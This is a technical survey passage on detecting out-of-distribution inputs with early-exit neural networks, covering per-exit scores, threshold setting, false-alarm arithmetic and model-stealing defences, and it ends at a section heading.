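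$$C_\ell(x) = \rho_\ell - \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert h_i - h(x) \rVert^2}$$

Here the $h_i$ are training features, the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho_\ell$ are learned, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The sum is large near the training features, which makes the score negative, and approaches zero far from them, which makes the score positive. The final score is the maximum over all layers, so one detector can flag an image that all the others accept.

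They tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their method had the best average AUROC in all six combinations. For VGG-16, a 16-layer network, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the average was 0.860, compared with 0.753 for the best of four other methods. Much of this advantage comes from simple images such as textures and single colours. On LSUN scenes, with a different network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.844, while ODIN reached 0.940 using only the final output. Taking the maximum seems to let errors at shallow layers override some correct decisions at deep ones.

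In a test that mixed all five OOD collections, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 reached 0.916 with the last detector alone and 0.937 with the maximum over all 13 detectors, so the other 12 added only 0.021.

OOD test photographs are often much larger than CIFAR images, so researchers shrink them first. Wang and colleagues also found that a common way of doing this leaves jagged artefacts that make the images easy to detect, so they used a better method. The artefacts may explain MOOD's odd result on CIFAR-10, where a shallow exit did best on shrunken scene photographs. Those photographs also had larger file sizes than the ID images on average, as one would expect if shrinking had added fine detail.

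The 2022 design saves no computation, because the maximum requires a score from every layer. Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024), in *Efficient out-of-distribution detection via layer-adaptive scoring and early stopping*, add a way to stop. They convert each layer's score into a probability, using the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of that layer's scores on the ID training images:

$$P_\ell(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{C_\ell(x) - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

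$\Phi$ gives the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A layer votes "OOD" when $P_\ell$ exceeds 0.99, meaning its score is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the ID mean. The network stops once it has enough OOD votes. If it never gets enough, the system uses the maximum score instead.

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the differences in spread that MOOD's adjustment leaves and lets every layer use the same threshold. Wang, Zhao and Chen rejected a separate threshold for each layer because they expected it to need a large validation set and to carry over poorly to new kinds of OOD input. Their own method still has this problem, since they used 500 OOD images to choose how many votes to require.

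Average savings ranged from 19% to 65%, depending on the network and the ID data. Savings reached 99% on single-colour images and were as low as 3% on LSUN. These figures seem to count only the OOD images, because an ID image normally has to pass through every layer before the system accepts it. For a 34-layer network, stopping early lowered the average detection AUROC from 0.948 to 0.932 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.834 to 0.807 on CIFAR-100, but for VGG-16 it slightly improved both averages.

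### Separate tests for accepting and rejecting

High entropy can come from a difficult ID image or from an OOD image that fits none of the classes. Dymond, Stein and Gunn, in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty at inference time for early-exit power saving*, found that entropy alone could not distinguish these cases well. They therefore use entropy to accept an image and distance to reject it. At each exit the system takes these steps:

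1. If the entropy is below a threshold $\lambda$, it returns the predicted class.
2. Otherwise, if the distance to the 50th nearest training image is above a threshold $\delta$, it rejects the image.
3. If neither holds, it continues to the next exit.

An OOD image that the head classifies confidently leaves at the first step, so the system never checks its distance. Checking distance first would catch more of these images but would require a search for every image at every exit it reaches.

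They tested an 18-layer network with four exits, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The AUROC of distance at each exit was:

| Exit | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Textures | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Distance was a weak score at the first exit on all four collections, so a detector that uses it can seldom reject images there without also rejecting many ID images. SVHN was the only collection on which distance worked best at an exit before the last.

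Dymond and colleagues' main result, detection of about 90% of OOD images, is for SVHN, with settings that reduce ID accuracy by a tenth relative to the original. When they allowed a relative loss of 1%, the best setting detected 13% of CIFAR-100 images and 33% of textures, with the other two collections in between. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the savings reached 31%, again with the least cautious setting.

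### Spending computation near the boundary

The usual early-exit rule sends every uncertain input deeper, in case a later layer finds the right class. In OOD detection the only question is whether to accept or reject, and a very high uncertainty score may already settle it. Xia and Bouganis, in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore pass an input on only when its uncertainty $U(x)$ lies close to the boundary between accepting and rejecting:

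$$\text{continue if } t_1 \le U(x) \le t_2$$

Suppose the detector rejects inputs with an uncertainty above 0.5 and the window runs from 0.4 to 0.6. An input at 0.1 is immediately accepted and one at 0.95 is immediately rejected, while one at 0.55 continues to the next exit. The ordinary rule would have used more computation on the input at 0.95, even though another exit is unlikely to change the decision.

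Xia and Bouganis mostly tested cascades of two complete networks instead of exits within one network. They chose a window that contained 20% of the ID images. In one test, the system had to reject likely mistakes on ID images, and they measured the share of images it could accept while keeping errors among them at 5%. One network accepted 54.2%, two networks accepted 57.5%, and the cascade accepted 57.0% with 20% more computation than a single network. The window also worked on MSDNet's exits, but again for rejecting mistakes and not for detecting OOD images.

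For OOD detection with energy as the score, the cascades usually matched or outperformed larger single networks for the same computation. In some cases they slowed down because many OOD images fell inside the window. This is likely when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, since the boundary then lies where ID images are rare and OOD images may be common. Recalculating the window on the actual mix of incoming images fixed the problem. Someone who copies a model by sending it mostly OOD queries could cause the same slowdown, and recalculating the window would then let those queries influence the detector's settings.

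### Voting between exits

In *Two Birds One Stone*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied early exits to short user requests, such as questions to a bank. The classes are intents, for example checking a balance, and a request with an intent outside the training data counts as OOD. They attached an exit to each of the 12 layers of BERT, a widely used language model. Confidence kept rising with depth, but the gap between ID and OOD requests peaked at a middle layer and then shrank, so a deeper exit can give higher confidence but be worse at detecting OOD requests.

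Each exit votes for one intent or for "OOD". To decide on "OOD", it uses the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the training features are around the request with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The system stops after exit $l$ when the leading option has enough votes:

$$\frac{\text{votes for the leading option}}{l^{\gamma}} > \text{threshold}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and the votes "OOD", "refund", "OOD", "OOD", the ratio is 1 after the first exit, 0.71 after the second, 1.15 after the third and 1.5 after the fourth. If the threshold is 1.4, the system stops at the fourth exit and flags the request. A single unusual vote delays the decision but doesn't determine it, unlike in the 2022 design by Wang, Zhao and colleagues.

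On banking requests, with a quarter of the 77 intents as ID classes and all OOD requests counted as one class, this reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the best earlier method. With the same training, a rule that stops when several exits in a row agree reached 87.5%, and choosing exits at random reached 84.9%. Zhou and colleagues report speed-ups between 1.12 and 2.41 times across their datasets. They calculate these from the number of layers, so the figures exclude the time spent computing the outlier factor at each exit.

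### Rejecting without classifying

Some networks already have gates between layers that control whether the next layers are skipped. In *SkipOOD*, Haque, Raman and colleagues (2024) place an uncertainty score and a small exit detector at each gate. They report competitive detection while using nearly 50% fewer resources. The detector can stop an OOD input without the network classifying it at a shallow layer.

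Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Halt the Hallucination* that early layers should never classify, because they process small patches of an image without the wider context needed to determine what it means. They argue that classifying at these layers increases speed but reduces reliability. Their system, Cascaded Early Rejection, uses early layers only to reject inputs and assigns classes only at the final layer.

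The check near the input measures texture by applying a fixed filter, the Laplacian, to the first layer's output. The filter computes how much each value differs from its neighbours. Where every value is 10, the response is 0. If one value is 50 and its four neighbours are 10, the response is 4 × 50 − 40 = 160. The system averages the responses in the most active channels and rejects an image if its average falls outside the range for in-distribution images.

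A later check compares the image's features with a typical direction for each class:

$$E(h) = -\log \sum_j \exp\left(\kappa_j\, \frac{h \cdot \mu_j}{\lVert h \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the typical direction for class $j$ and $\kappa_j$ is a scaling factor. Dividing by the length of $h$ leaves only its direction, so the feature vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) get the same score. With ordinary energy, the longer vector could be scored as much more familiar. Peng and colleagues argue that removing length matters at intermediate layers because sharp edges and noise make features longer without making them more meaningful.

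With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, average FPR95 fell from 33.6% for the best earlier method to 22.8%, with about 32% less computation. Most of the improvement came from MNIST, where FPR95 fell from 34.5% to 0.05%, and from textures and iSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The new method was slightly worse on two other scene collections. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its FPR95 was 12.9%, compared with 12.5% for a nearest-neighbour method. The texture check alone stopped over 60% of iSUN images, but it responds to fine detail, so it could be detecting artefacts from shrinking the photographs.

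They also damaged CIFAR-100 images to imitate hardware faults. For dead pixels and stripes, FPR95 was 3.3%, compared with 25.6% for the best earlier method. An operator may want to know about a broken camera, but the damaged images still show familiar classes, so researchers who define OOD inputs as new classes would count many of these detections as false alarms.

MOOD's results partly support Peng and colleagues' objection to classifying at shallow layers, since ID accuracy was only 65.4% at the first exit. The problem matters less for MOOD overall because most ID photographs have large files and go to deeper exits, which kept overall accuracy within 0.2 points of the last exit's. Peng and colleagues also incorrectly describe MOOD as using confidence to exit early.

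### Attackers in these designs

Of these detectors, only the one by Dymond and colleagues has published results for deliberately altered images. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Small changes were hard to detect, but large ones were easier, and the first exit was the best at detecting changes at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. With a relative accuracy loss of 1%, the system either rejected or correctly classified 41% of the altered images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 67% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attack tried only to change the predicted class, so it was not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the distance check could also keep the image's features close to those of ordinary training images.

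Zhou and colleagues use a similar technique in training. They look for small changes to a request's features that raise the loss most, and train the exits to keep the original label despite those changes. Their aim is to make the exits more reliable around familiar requests, and they don't test the technique against an attacker. Haque and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as a reason to detect OOD inputs early, but their main results are about detection and resource use. The other designs don't account for attackers.

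An attacker could easily manipulate MOOD's route. Anyone can compute the size of a PNG file, and adding faint noise makes it larger while smoothing makes it smaller. An attacker could push an image towards a deeper or shallower exit without sending any queries, and would need only a rough idea of the largest ID file's size to predict which exit the image would take. The same changes would affect the texture check in Cascaded Early Rejection. With a confidence route, the exit depends on the network's outputs and thresholds, which an outsider cannot calculate from the image alone.

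## Setting the threshold at each exit

An early-exit detector can have stopping thresholds for returning an answer and rejection thresholds for flagging an input as unfamiliar. The thresholds affect one another because changing one at the first exit changes which inputs reach the second.

### Percentiles of in-distribution scores

The simplest procedure needs only held-out ID images. To flag 5% of ID images at an exit, the operator runs 1,000 of them through the network, sorts the images by score at that exit, and puts the threshold between the 50th and 51st most suspicious scores. Repeating this at every exit usually gives different thresholds, because the scores differ from exit to exit.

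Stopping thresholds can come from percentiles too. Kubaty and colleagues first fix the share of images that should leave at each exit, using a single number $q$. With $n$ exits, including the final classifier, the share at exit $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{q^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} q^{\,k-1}}$$

For four exits and $q = 0.5$, the shares of inputs that stop at each exit are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. Out of 1,000 validation images, the first threshold is set so that the 533 most confident ones stop. The second must then stop 267 of the remaining 467, so its value depends on the first.

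Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of data. If an exit should flag only 1% of ID images, ten images out of 1,000 determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

### The arithmetic of repeated tests

Suppose that each of five exits may reject an input, and that each wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. The total false-alarm rate is 5% if all five exits flag the same inputs and 25% if no two exits ever flag the same one. If the errors are independent, it is

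$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 = 22.6\%$$

MOOD's greedy route, which did poorly, used five thresholds of this kind.

With five exits, an error rate of 1% at each exit keeps the total at or below 5%, however the errors overlap. If the errors were independent, the rate at each exit could rise only to 1.02%.

The stricter thresholds also catch fewer OOD inputs. Suppose the scores at every exit follow a bell curve, with OOD inputs averaging two standard deviations above ID inputs. An exit that flags 5% of ID inputs catches 64% of OOD inputs, while one that flags 1% catches 37%. Five exits at 1% each catch 90% if their results are independent, but only 37% if they all flag the same inputs. Exits in one network share much of their computation, so a real detector probably falls between the two.

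An operator can measure the overlap. One way is to convert each score to its percentile among the ID scores at that exit and keep only the most suspicious percentile for each ID image. A single cut-off that 5% of these percentiles exceed gives a total false-alarm rate of about 5%, whatever the overlap.

The exits don't need equal shares of the 5% either. In Dymond and colleagues' tests, distance was a weak score at the first exit, so a designer might allow a false-alarm rate of only 0.2% there and leave the rest for later exits. This is a good reason to use different thresholds even if nobody attacks the system.

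Repeated tests let more OOD inputs through when any exit may accept an input. If each of five exits would accept 25% of OOD inputs, and their errors are independent, the classifier as a whole accepts about 76%. The ordinary confidence rule works this way because one overconfident head can stop the computation.

### Accepting, rejecting or passing on

With two thresholds per exit, a detector can accept or reject clear cases and pass on the rest. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) used this design to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The detector is a separate three-layer network on a small device such as a phone. It checks each image before the device sends it to a classifier in the cloud.

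The score at each layer is the average size of the layer's outputs. Moitra and colleagues call it energy, although it is unrelated to the energy computed from logits. They train each layer to score natural images near 0.1, and the three successive layers to score adversarial images near 0.9, 1.3 and 2, respectively.

They set the boundaries from the scores of 1,000 natural images. At the first two layers, the detector accepts an image that scores below the 62nd percentile, rejects one above the 97th, and passes on the 35% in between. The last layer has a single boundary at the 92nd percentile. If the layers' scores are independent, the total false-alarm rate is

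$$0.03 + 0.35 \times 0.03 + 0.35^2 \times 0.08 = 5.0\%$$

If every layer ranks the natural images in the same order, the total false-alarm rate rises to 8%, because the first layer rejects the top 3% and the last layer rejects the next 5%. Overlap therefore increases false alarms here, but it reduces them when every exit can only reject an input or pass it on.

The published results fit this estimate. The share of natural images that the whole system accepted and classified correctly fell from 62% to 59% on CIFAR-100 and from 53% to 50% on Tiny ImageNet, so the system lost 5% to 6% of the images that the classifier would have got right. Early decisions cut the energy used for detection by 66%. Raising the lower boundary let the first layers accept more images, which saved more energy but made detection worse.

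The AUROC was above 0.96 for most attacks, but for two stronger ones it was only about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Moitra and colleagues call some of these tests "white-box", by which they mean that the test attacks came from the same classifier as the attacks used to train the detector. The term usually means that the attacker knows the system under attack. None of the attacks used the detector's weights or boundaries, or was designed to keep its score low, so the tests were not adaptive. An attacker who knew the detector could also aim for a low score. A score below the first layer's lower boundary would be enough, because the detector then accepts the image without running the other two layers.

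Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use two scores for the three-way choice. At each layer, a small extra classifier first rates how hard the input is. If the rating reaches one threshold, the system hands the input to an expert, such as a person or a larger model. Otherwise the exit head compares its confidence with a second threshold and either answers or passes the input on. Checking hardness first can catch inputs that the head would classify confidently but wrongly. Dymond and colleagues' method accepts such inputs before it measures distance. Bajpai and Hanawal report half the risk of a wrong prediction at about twice the speed of the full network. But the extra classifiers learn from ID examples labelled easy or hard, and an OOD input may not resemble the hard ones.

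### Putting the exits on a common scale

MOOD can use a single threshold because it first subtracts each exit's average ID score. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) similarly converts confidence to accuracy. At each exit, the method sorts held-out images into 50 bands of confidence and records how often that exit's classifier is right in each band. A new image stops at the first exit where its band's accuracy reaches a chosen target.

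The same accuracy target can require different confidence thresholds at different exits. For example, to be right 90% of the time, the head might need a confidence of 0.92 at the first exit but 0.97 at a later one. Mofakhami and colleagues found that overconfidence grew with depth in an eight-exit MSDNet trained on CIFAR-100. Equal accuracy would therefore tend to require confidence thresholds that rise with depth, as the default thresholds of Luan and colleagues do.

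In some other networks, early exits can be confidently wrong. Mofakhami and colleagues also describe a photograph of a snake that left a transformer at its fifth layer with the wrong class because the early heads were too confident. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) found that a language model assigned high confidence to the wrong class at its fourth layer for about 12% of inputs. Networks like these may need stricter thresholds near the input. Thresholds that rise from one exit to the next are therefore not safer in general, so the operator has to measure each exit.

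The accuracy scale is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs. If a cat-or-dog classifier assigns a confidence of 0.95 to an image of a truck, the scale gives that image the accuracy measured on cats and dogs at that confidence.

Calibration is a related way to align the exits. An exit is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 70% of the images it classifies with a confidence of 0.7. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen on held-out data. Kubaty and colleagues found that this helped early-exit networks only slightly. Calibration raised the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet from 48.2% to 48.9% when the network was limited to a quarter of its full computation.

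Their percentile thresholds help explain the small gain. If calibration raises or lowers all the confidences at an exit but keeps the images in the same order, the percentile threshold moves with them and the same images stop. Calibration can therefore change the result only by reordering images. Temperature scaling does reorder some of them. One of Kubaty and colleagues' examples has two images with these class probabilities:

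| | Probabilities | Confidence | Confidence at $T = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Image B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Image B overtakes image A because its top class has no close rival.

Kubaty and colleagues also took an MSDNet with calibrated exits, trained on CIFAR-100, and made it overconfident by multiplying each exit's temperature by 0.3. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and computation. Calibration matches an exit's confidence to its chance of being right, but doesn't account for whether a later exit would do better. They therefore trained small networks to predict when to stop, either because the current exit is right or because no later one will be. In the ResNet-34 test, this raised accuracy to 50.7%. But no exit can correctly classify an image from a new class, so the correct decision is to stop at once,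 just as it is for an easy image from a known class. A score that predicts when to stop can therefore save computation and still be useless for telling these two kinds of image apart.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that works on held-out data may do worse on new data because the held-out sample happened to be favorable. Risk control adds a safety margin to account for this. *Fast yet Safe*, by Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, applies risk control to early exits, with one threshold $t$ for all of them. Its main measure of risk, $R(t)$, is the average loss of the early-exit answers minus the average loss of the full network's answers. The operator chooses a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$, for example 0.05.

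The naive method takes the lowest threshold whose measured risk $\hat R(t)$ on $n$ held-out images is at most $\varepsilon$. A small correction gives a guarantee on average over possible held-out samples:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. With 100 images, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the measured risk can be at most 0.0405. The early exits may therefore cause four extra mistakes on the held-out images, where the naive method allows five.

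A stronger version replaces the measured risk with an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Both versions assume that accuracy improves with depth on average. Jazbec and colleagues found this generally true of the image networks they examined. In their experiments, the guarantees held even with about 100 held-out images.

They control lost accuracy, but the same idea could control false alarms. The loss would be 1 if any exit flags an ID image and 0 otherwise, so it would account for repeated tests without assuming how much the exits' false alarms overlap. With 1,000 ID images and a limit of 5%, the naive method allows 50 flagged images and the corrected average allows 49. A guarantee that holds with 90% probability allows about 40, using an exact binomial bound. The operator could keep graded thresholds by fixing the differences between them and moving them all up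 or down together.

Such a guarantee would cover only ID inputs from the same source as the held-out images. It would not establish how many OOD inputs the detector catches.

### When the inputs change

Thresholds can become outdated even if the network stays the same. Suppose suspicion scores follow a bell curve and a dirty camera lens raises every ID score by half a standard deviation. An exit that used to flag 5% of ID images now flags 12.6%, and one that used to flag 1% now flags 3.4%. The false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor at the stricter threshold, and in a network with five exits, the rate may rise at all of them at once.

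Bajpai and Hanawal therefore let the threshold change while the system is running. Their method treats ten values between 0.5 and 1 as options in a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. For each input, it picks the threshold whose average reward so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried thresholds, is highest. The reward is the confidence multiplied by an estimate of how reliable that confidence is, minus a small penalty for each layer used. Computing the reward requires no correct labels, so the method can keep learning after deployment.

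They tested this by adding noise to photographs that a model had to caption. These are the scores on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, at the lowest and highest noise levels:

| Method | Low noise | High noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 142.5 | 128.6 | 13.9 |
| Adaptive threshold | 139.7 | 125.5 | 14.2 |
| Fixed threshold from risk control | 134.3 | 116.9 | 17.4 |
| BEEM, which combines several exits | 132.0 | 104.5 | 27.5 |

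The adaptive method lost only slightly more than the full network did. But its reliability estimate also differs from the scores the other methods use, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from moving the threshold.

Bajpai and Hanawal use the same threshold at every exit and leave separate thresholds to future work. With ten possible thresholds at each of four exits, the bandit would have 10,000 combinations to try. Adapting the threshold is also risky on a public interface. Luan and colleagues give their simulated attacker 20 million queries against the CIFAR-10 model, and an attacker who sent that many inputs could largely determine which threshold the bandit learns.

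### Searching for separate thresholds

Trying every combination of thresholds quickly becomes impractical, since ten possible values at each of eight exits give 100 million possibilities (Mofakhami and colleagues). Wang, Cardiff and colleagues (2024), in *DyCE*, avoid this by changing one exit at a time. They argue that a uniform threshold is too rigid because the exits are fairly independent and each works well under different conditions.

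Their search minimises a weighted sum of lost accuracy and computation:

$$\lambda\,(1 - A) + (1 - \lambda)\,C$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is computation, both relative to the original network, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. Suppose one set of thresholds keeps 99% of the accuracy with 80% of the computation, and another keeps 97% with 60%. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the totals are 0.089 and 0.087, so the second set is better because its total is lower. With $\lambda = 0.95$ they are 0.050 and 0.059, so the first set is better.

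The faster version of the search goes through the exits once, from first to last. It found 100 configurations for a 50-layer network in 1.5 minutes. For a 152-layer network, the method reduced computation by 23.5% while losing less than 0.5% of the accuracy. The sum doesn't include false alarms or OOD inputs, so the thresholds that are best for this purpose may be poor for detection.

Luan and colleagues propose a search with a very different aim. They want thresholds $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that make a stolen copy as inaccurate as possible:

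$$\min_{r}\; A_{\text{clone}}(r), \qquad 0.85 \le r_i \le 1$$

The owner of the model simulates the theft. If the victim model classifies CIFAR-10 images and the real attacker might query it with ImageNet pictures, the owner uses a third dataset, such as CIFAR-100, for the simulated queries. This avoids fitting the thresholds to the attacker's own images, which the owner would not know in advance. Each trial has three steps:

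1. A program called SMAC3 proposes a set of thresholds.
2. The owner trains the early-exit network, queries it with the third dataset and trains a clone on the answers.
3. The owner measures the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images and returns the result to SMAC3.

SMAC3 uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next thresholds to try, sometimes near the best ones found and sometimes in untested areas. Each trial involves training a clone, so it matters which thresholds are tried. The thresholds don't appear in the training loss for the exit heads, so the owner could probably save time by training the heads once and retraining only the clone for each trial.

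The objective has no term for the victim's own accuracy. Nor does it count the ID images that leave at a shallow exit, which are the closest thing to false alarms in this design. A set of thresholds that sent many more customers' images to the weak first head would win if it lowered the clone's accuracy by even a tenth of a point. A safer search would add a limit, such as

$$A_{\text{victim}}(r) \ge A_{\text{original}} - 0.5\ \text{points}$$

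and a second limit on the share of ID images that leave early. The omission did no visible harm in the four threshold settings whose results Luan and colleagues publish, where victim accuracy was between 94.3% and 95.2%, compared with 94.9% for the undefended model. Average accuracy can still hide poor service to the few customers whose images leave at the first exit.

The range of 0.85 to 1 excludes very lax thresholds, but its upper end almost disables the defence. Confidence rarely reaches exactly 1, so if all four thresholds were set to 1, nearly every query would go to the original classifier.

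Random variation could also distort the search results. In Luan and colleagues' threshold experiments, clone accuracy typically varied by one to two points between repeated runs. If twenty sets of thresholds were equally good and the owner tested each once, with a standard deviation of two points, the best result would look almost four points better than the average by chance. Luan and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran or which thresholds the search returned. Their default values rise in even steps of 0.02 and look more as if they were chosen by hand. They explain the rising order by their training loss, saying that a lower threshold at the first exit lets OOD inputs leave early, while higher ones later on make ID inputs continue to deeper exits.

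The simulated thief in this search also sends ordinary queries and does not try to evade the defence. To choose thresholds that resist adaptive attacks, the owner would have to simulate an adaptive attack in each trial.

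## Measuring how well the exits separate the two kinds of input

Luan and colleagues published one exit distribution for their defended network, which has four exit heads followed by the original final classifier. These are the shares of inputs that left at each exit:

| Exit | ID inputs | OOD inputs | OOD share ÷ ID share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.41% | 54.90% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 33.78% | 0.84% | 0.02 |
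| 3 | 52.91% | 9.10% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 6.39% | 26.32% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.51% | 8.84% | 5.9 |

They conclude that ID inputs tend to leave at later exits than OOD inputs. This is true on average, but the difference is small, with a mean exit of 2.65 for ID inputs and 2.33 for OOD inputs. However, 35% of OOD inputs leave at the last two exits, where they are far more common than ID inputs.

### The exit number as a detector

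An operator could use the exit number as an OOD score. Luan and colleagues don't evaluate it as one, so the detection figures below are calculated from their table.

The simplest rule flags every input that leaves at the first exit as OOD. It catches 54.9% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. Extending the rule to the second exit would not be worthwhile, since it would catch only another 0.8% of OOD inputs and raise the false-alarm rate to 39.2%.

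For the AUROC, let $o_i$ be the share of OOD inputs at exit $i$ and $d_i$ the share of ID inputs. If an earlier exit counts as more suspicious, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i o_i \Big( \sum_{j>i} d_j + \tfrac{1}{2} d_i \Big) = 0.536 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.099) = 0.585$$

In a random pair of one OOD and one ID input, the OOD input leaves earlier 53.6% of the time, at the same exit 9.9% of the time, and later 36.6% of the time. These rates give an AUROC of 0.585, which is not much better than guessing, even though the first exit on its own is a useful signal.

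The exits separate the inputs much better in a different order. Ranking them by the last column of the table puts the first exit at the top, then the fifth, fourth, third and second. The AUROC rises to 0.910, and the operator can choose between these rules:

| Exits flagged | OOD inputs caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9% | 5.4% |
| 1 and 5 | 63.7% | 6.9% |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 90.1% | 13.3% |
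| 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 99.2% | 66.2% |

None of these rules gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The operator could reach 5% by flagging inputs at the first exit but letting about 8% of them through at random, which gives an FPR95 of 49%.

The 0.910 was calculated from the same table used to choose the order of the exits. Sampling error is probably a minor concern, because the differences between the shares are large. The bigger problem is that another source of OOD inputs could produce a different order. If its images left mostly at the second exit, the three-exit rule would miss most of them. A fair test would fix the order using one source of OOD inputs and measure detection on others.

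The OOD inputs in the table were synthetic queries generated by an attacker. Luan and colleagues don't name the dataset or the attack they used. In at least one of their attacks, the generator keeps training during the attack, so the exit distribution could change. They claim that graded thresholds push the ID and OOD distributions further apart, but they publish the distribution for only one set of thresholds. Confirming the claim would require the same table for uniform thresholds.

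### Why so many OOD inputs leave late

According to Luan and colleagues, some generated images reach the later exits because they are harder for the network to classify, which keeps its confidence low. They add that such images may differ greatly from the training data and would be poor material for training a clone.

This explains why those images pass the shallow heads, but not why 75% of the OOD inputs that reach the fourth exit stop there. With the default thresholds, an input stops there only if the head's confidence is at least 0.96, so the head is confident about most of the OOD inputs it receives, even though the entropy term was meant to make it uncertain about them. The term's small weight may be the reason.

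The 8.84% that reach the fifth exit get the original classifier's unaltered answer. If the same share applied to the 20 million queries in the CIFAR-10 attack, the attacker would receive almost 1.8 million undefended answers, mixed in with the others. Luan and colleagues argue that even OOD inputs that leave at the fourth exit get poor answers, because training weakens the link between features and labels, but this argument can only apply to the four heads.

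The first exit classifies 5.41% of in-distribution inputs, or roughly one in eighteen. In MOOD's network, the first exit was about ten percentage points less accurate than the last on CIFAR-100. A similar drop here would affect the inputs classified at the first exit.

### When OOD inputs are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The first-exit rule flags 55 of the 100 OOD inputs and 536 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so 9.3% of its flags are correct. The three-exit rule flags 90 of the OOD inputs and 1,318 of the ID inputs, so 6.4% of its flags are correct.

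| OOD share of traffic | Correct first-exit flags |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 53.0% |
| 50% | 91.0% |

If 1% of traffic is OOD, the first-exit rule would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.55%, a tenth of its actual rate, for half of its flags to be correct. Having a person review every flagged input would therefore be expensive in a service where OOD inputs are rare.

But someone stealing a model sends many queries, and an operator can look at all the queries from one account. Out of 100 queries, about 5 would leave at the first exit for an account with ordinary ID inputs, and about 55 for the attacker in the table. If the queries are independent, a cut-off of 25 would almost never misclassify either account. In practice, an honest customer with an unusual camera could exceed the cut-off on every batch, and an attacker could split the queries among accounts or mix in ordinary photographs.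 Luan and colleagues reject detection-based defences, arguing that they fail when attackers change their query distribution.

### OOD inputs close to the training data

Far-OOD inputs can be much easier to detect than near-OOD inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the detector separated handwritten digits from it perfectly (AUROC 1.000, FPR95 0%). On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, the AUROC was 0.918 and the FPR95 was 37.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the FPR95 was 60.1%.

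Karmacharya and colleagues combined features from several layers of a transformer trained on ImageNet. At the 95% setting, their detector accepted 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of images in SSB-Hard, which contains new classes similar to those in ImageNet. Both detectors use far more information than an exit number, which can take only five values in Luan and colleagues' network.

Confidence also falls less on unfamiliar subtypes of a known class than on corrupted images, even when both reduce accuracy equally. For example, a classifier that learned the class "dog" from some breeds might meet a breed it has never seen, which still belongs to that class. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares such unseen subtypes with corrupted images of the subtypes the classifier knows. The experiment adjusted the severity of each corruption until it reduced accuracy as much as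 the new subtypes did. Average confidence then fell by 17.3 percentage points for the corrupted images but only 9.9 for the new subtypes.

OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data could make the exit-based detector less accurate. Suppose half of the OOD inputs leave through the exits in the same proportions as the attack queries in Luan and colleagues' table, and the other half leave in the same proportions as ID inputs. The exits can't separate the second half from ID inputs, so the AUROC for that half is 0.5. The overall AUROC falls from 0.910 to 0.705, and the first-exit rule flags 30% of OOD inputs instead of 55%.

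### Corrupted ID images

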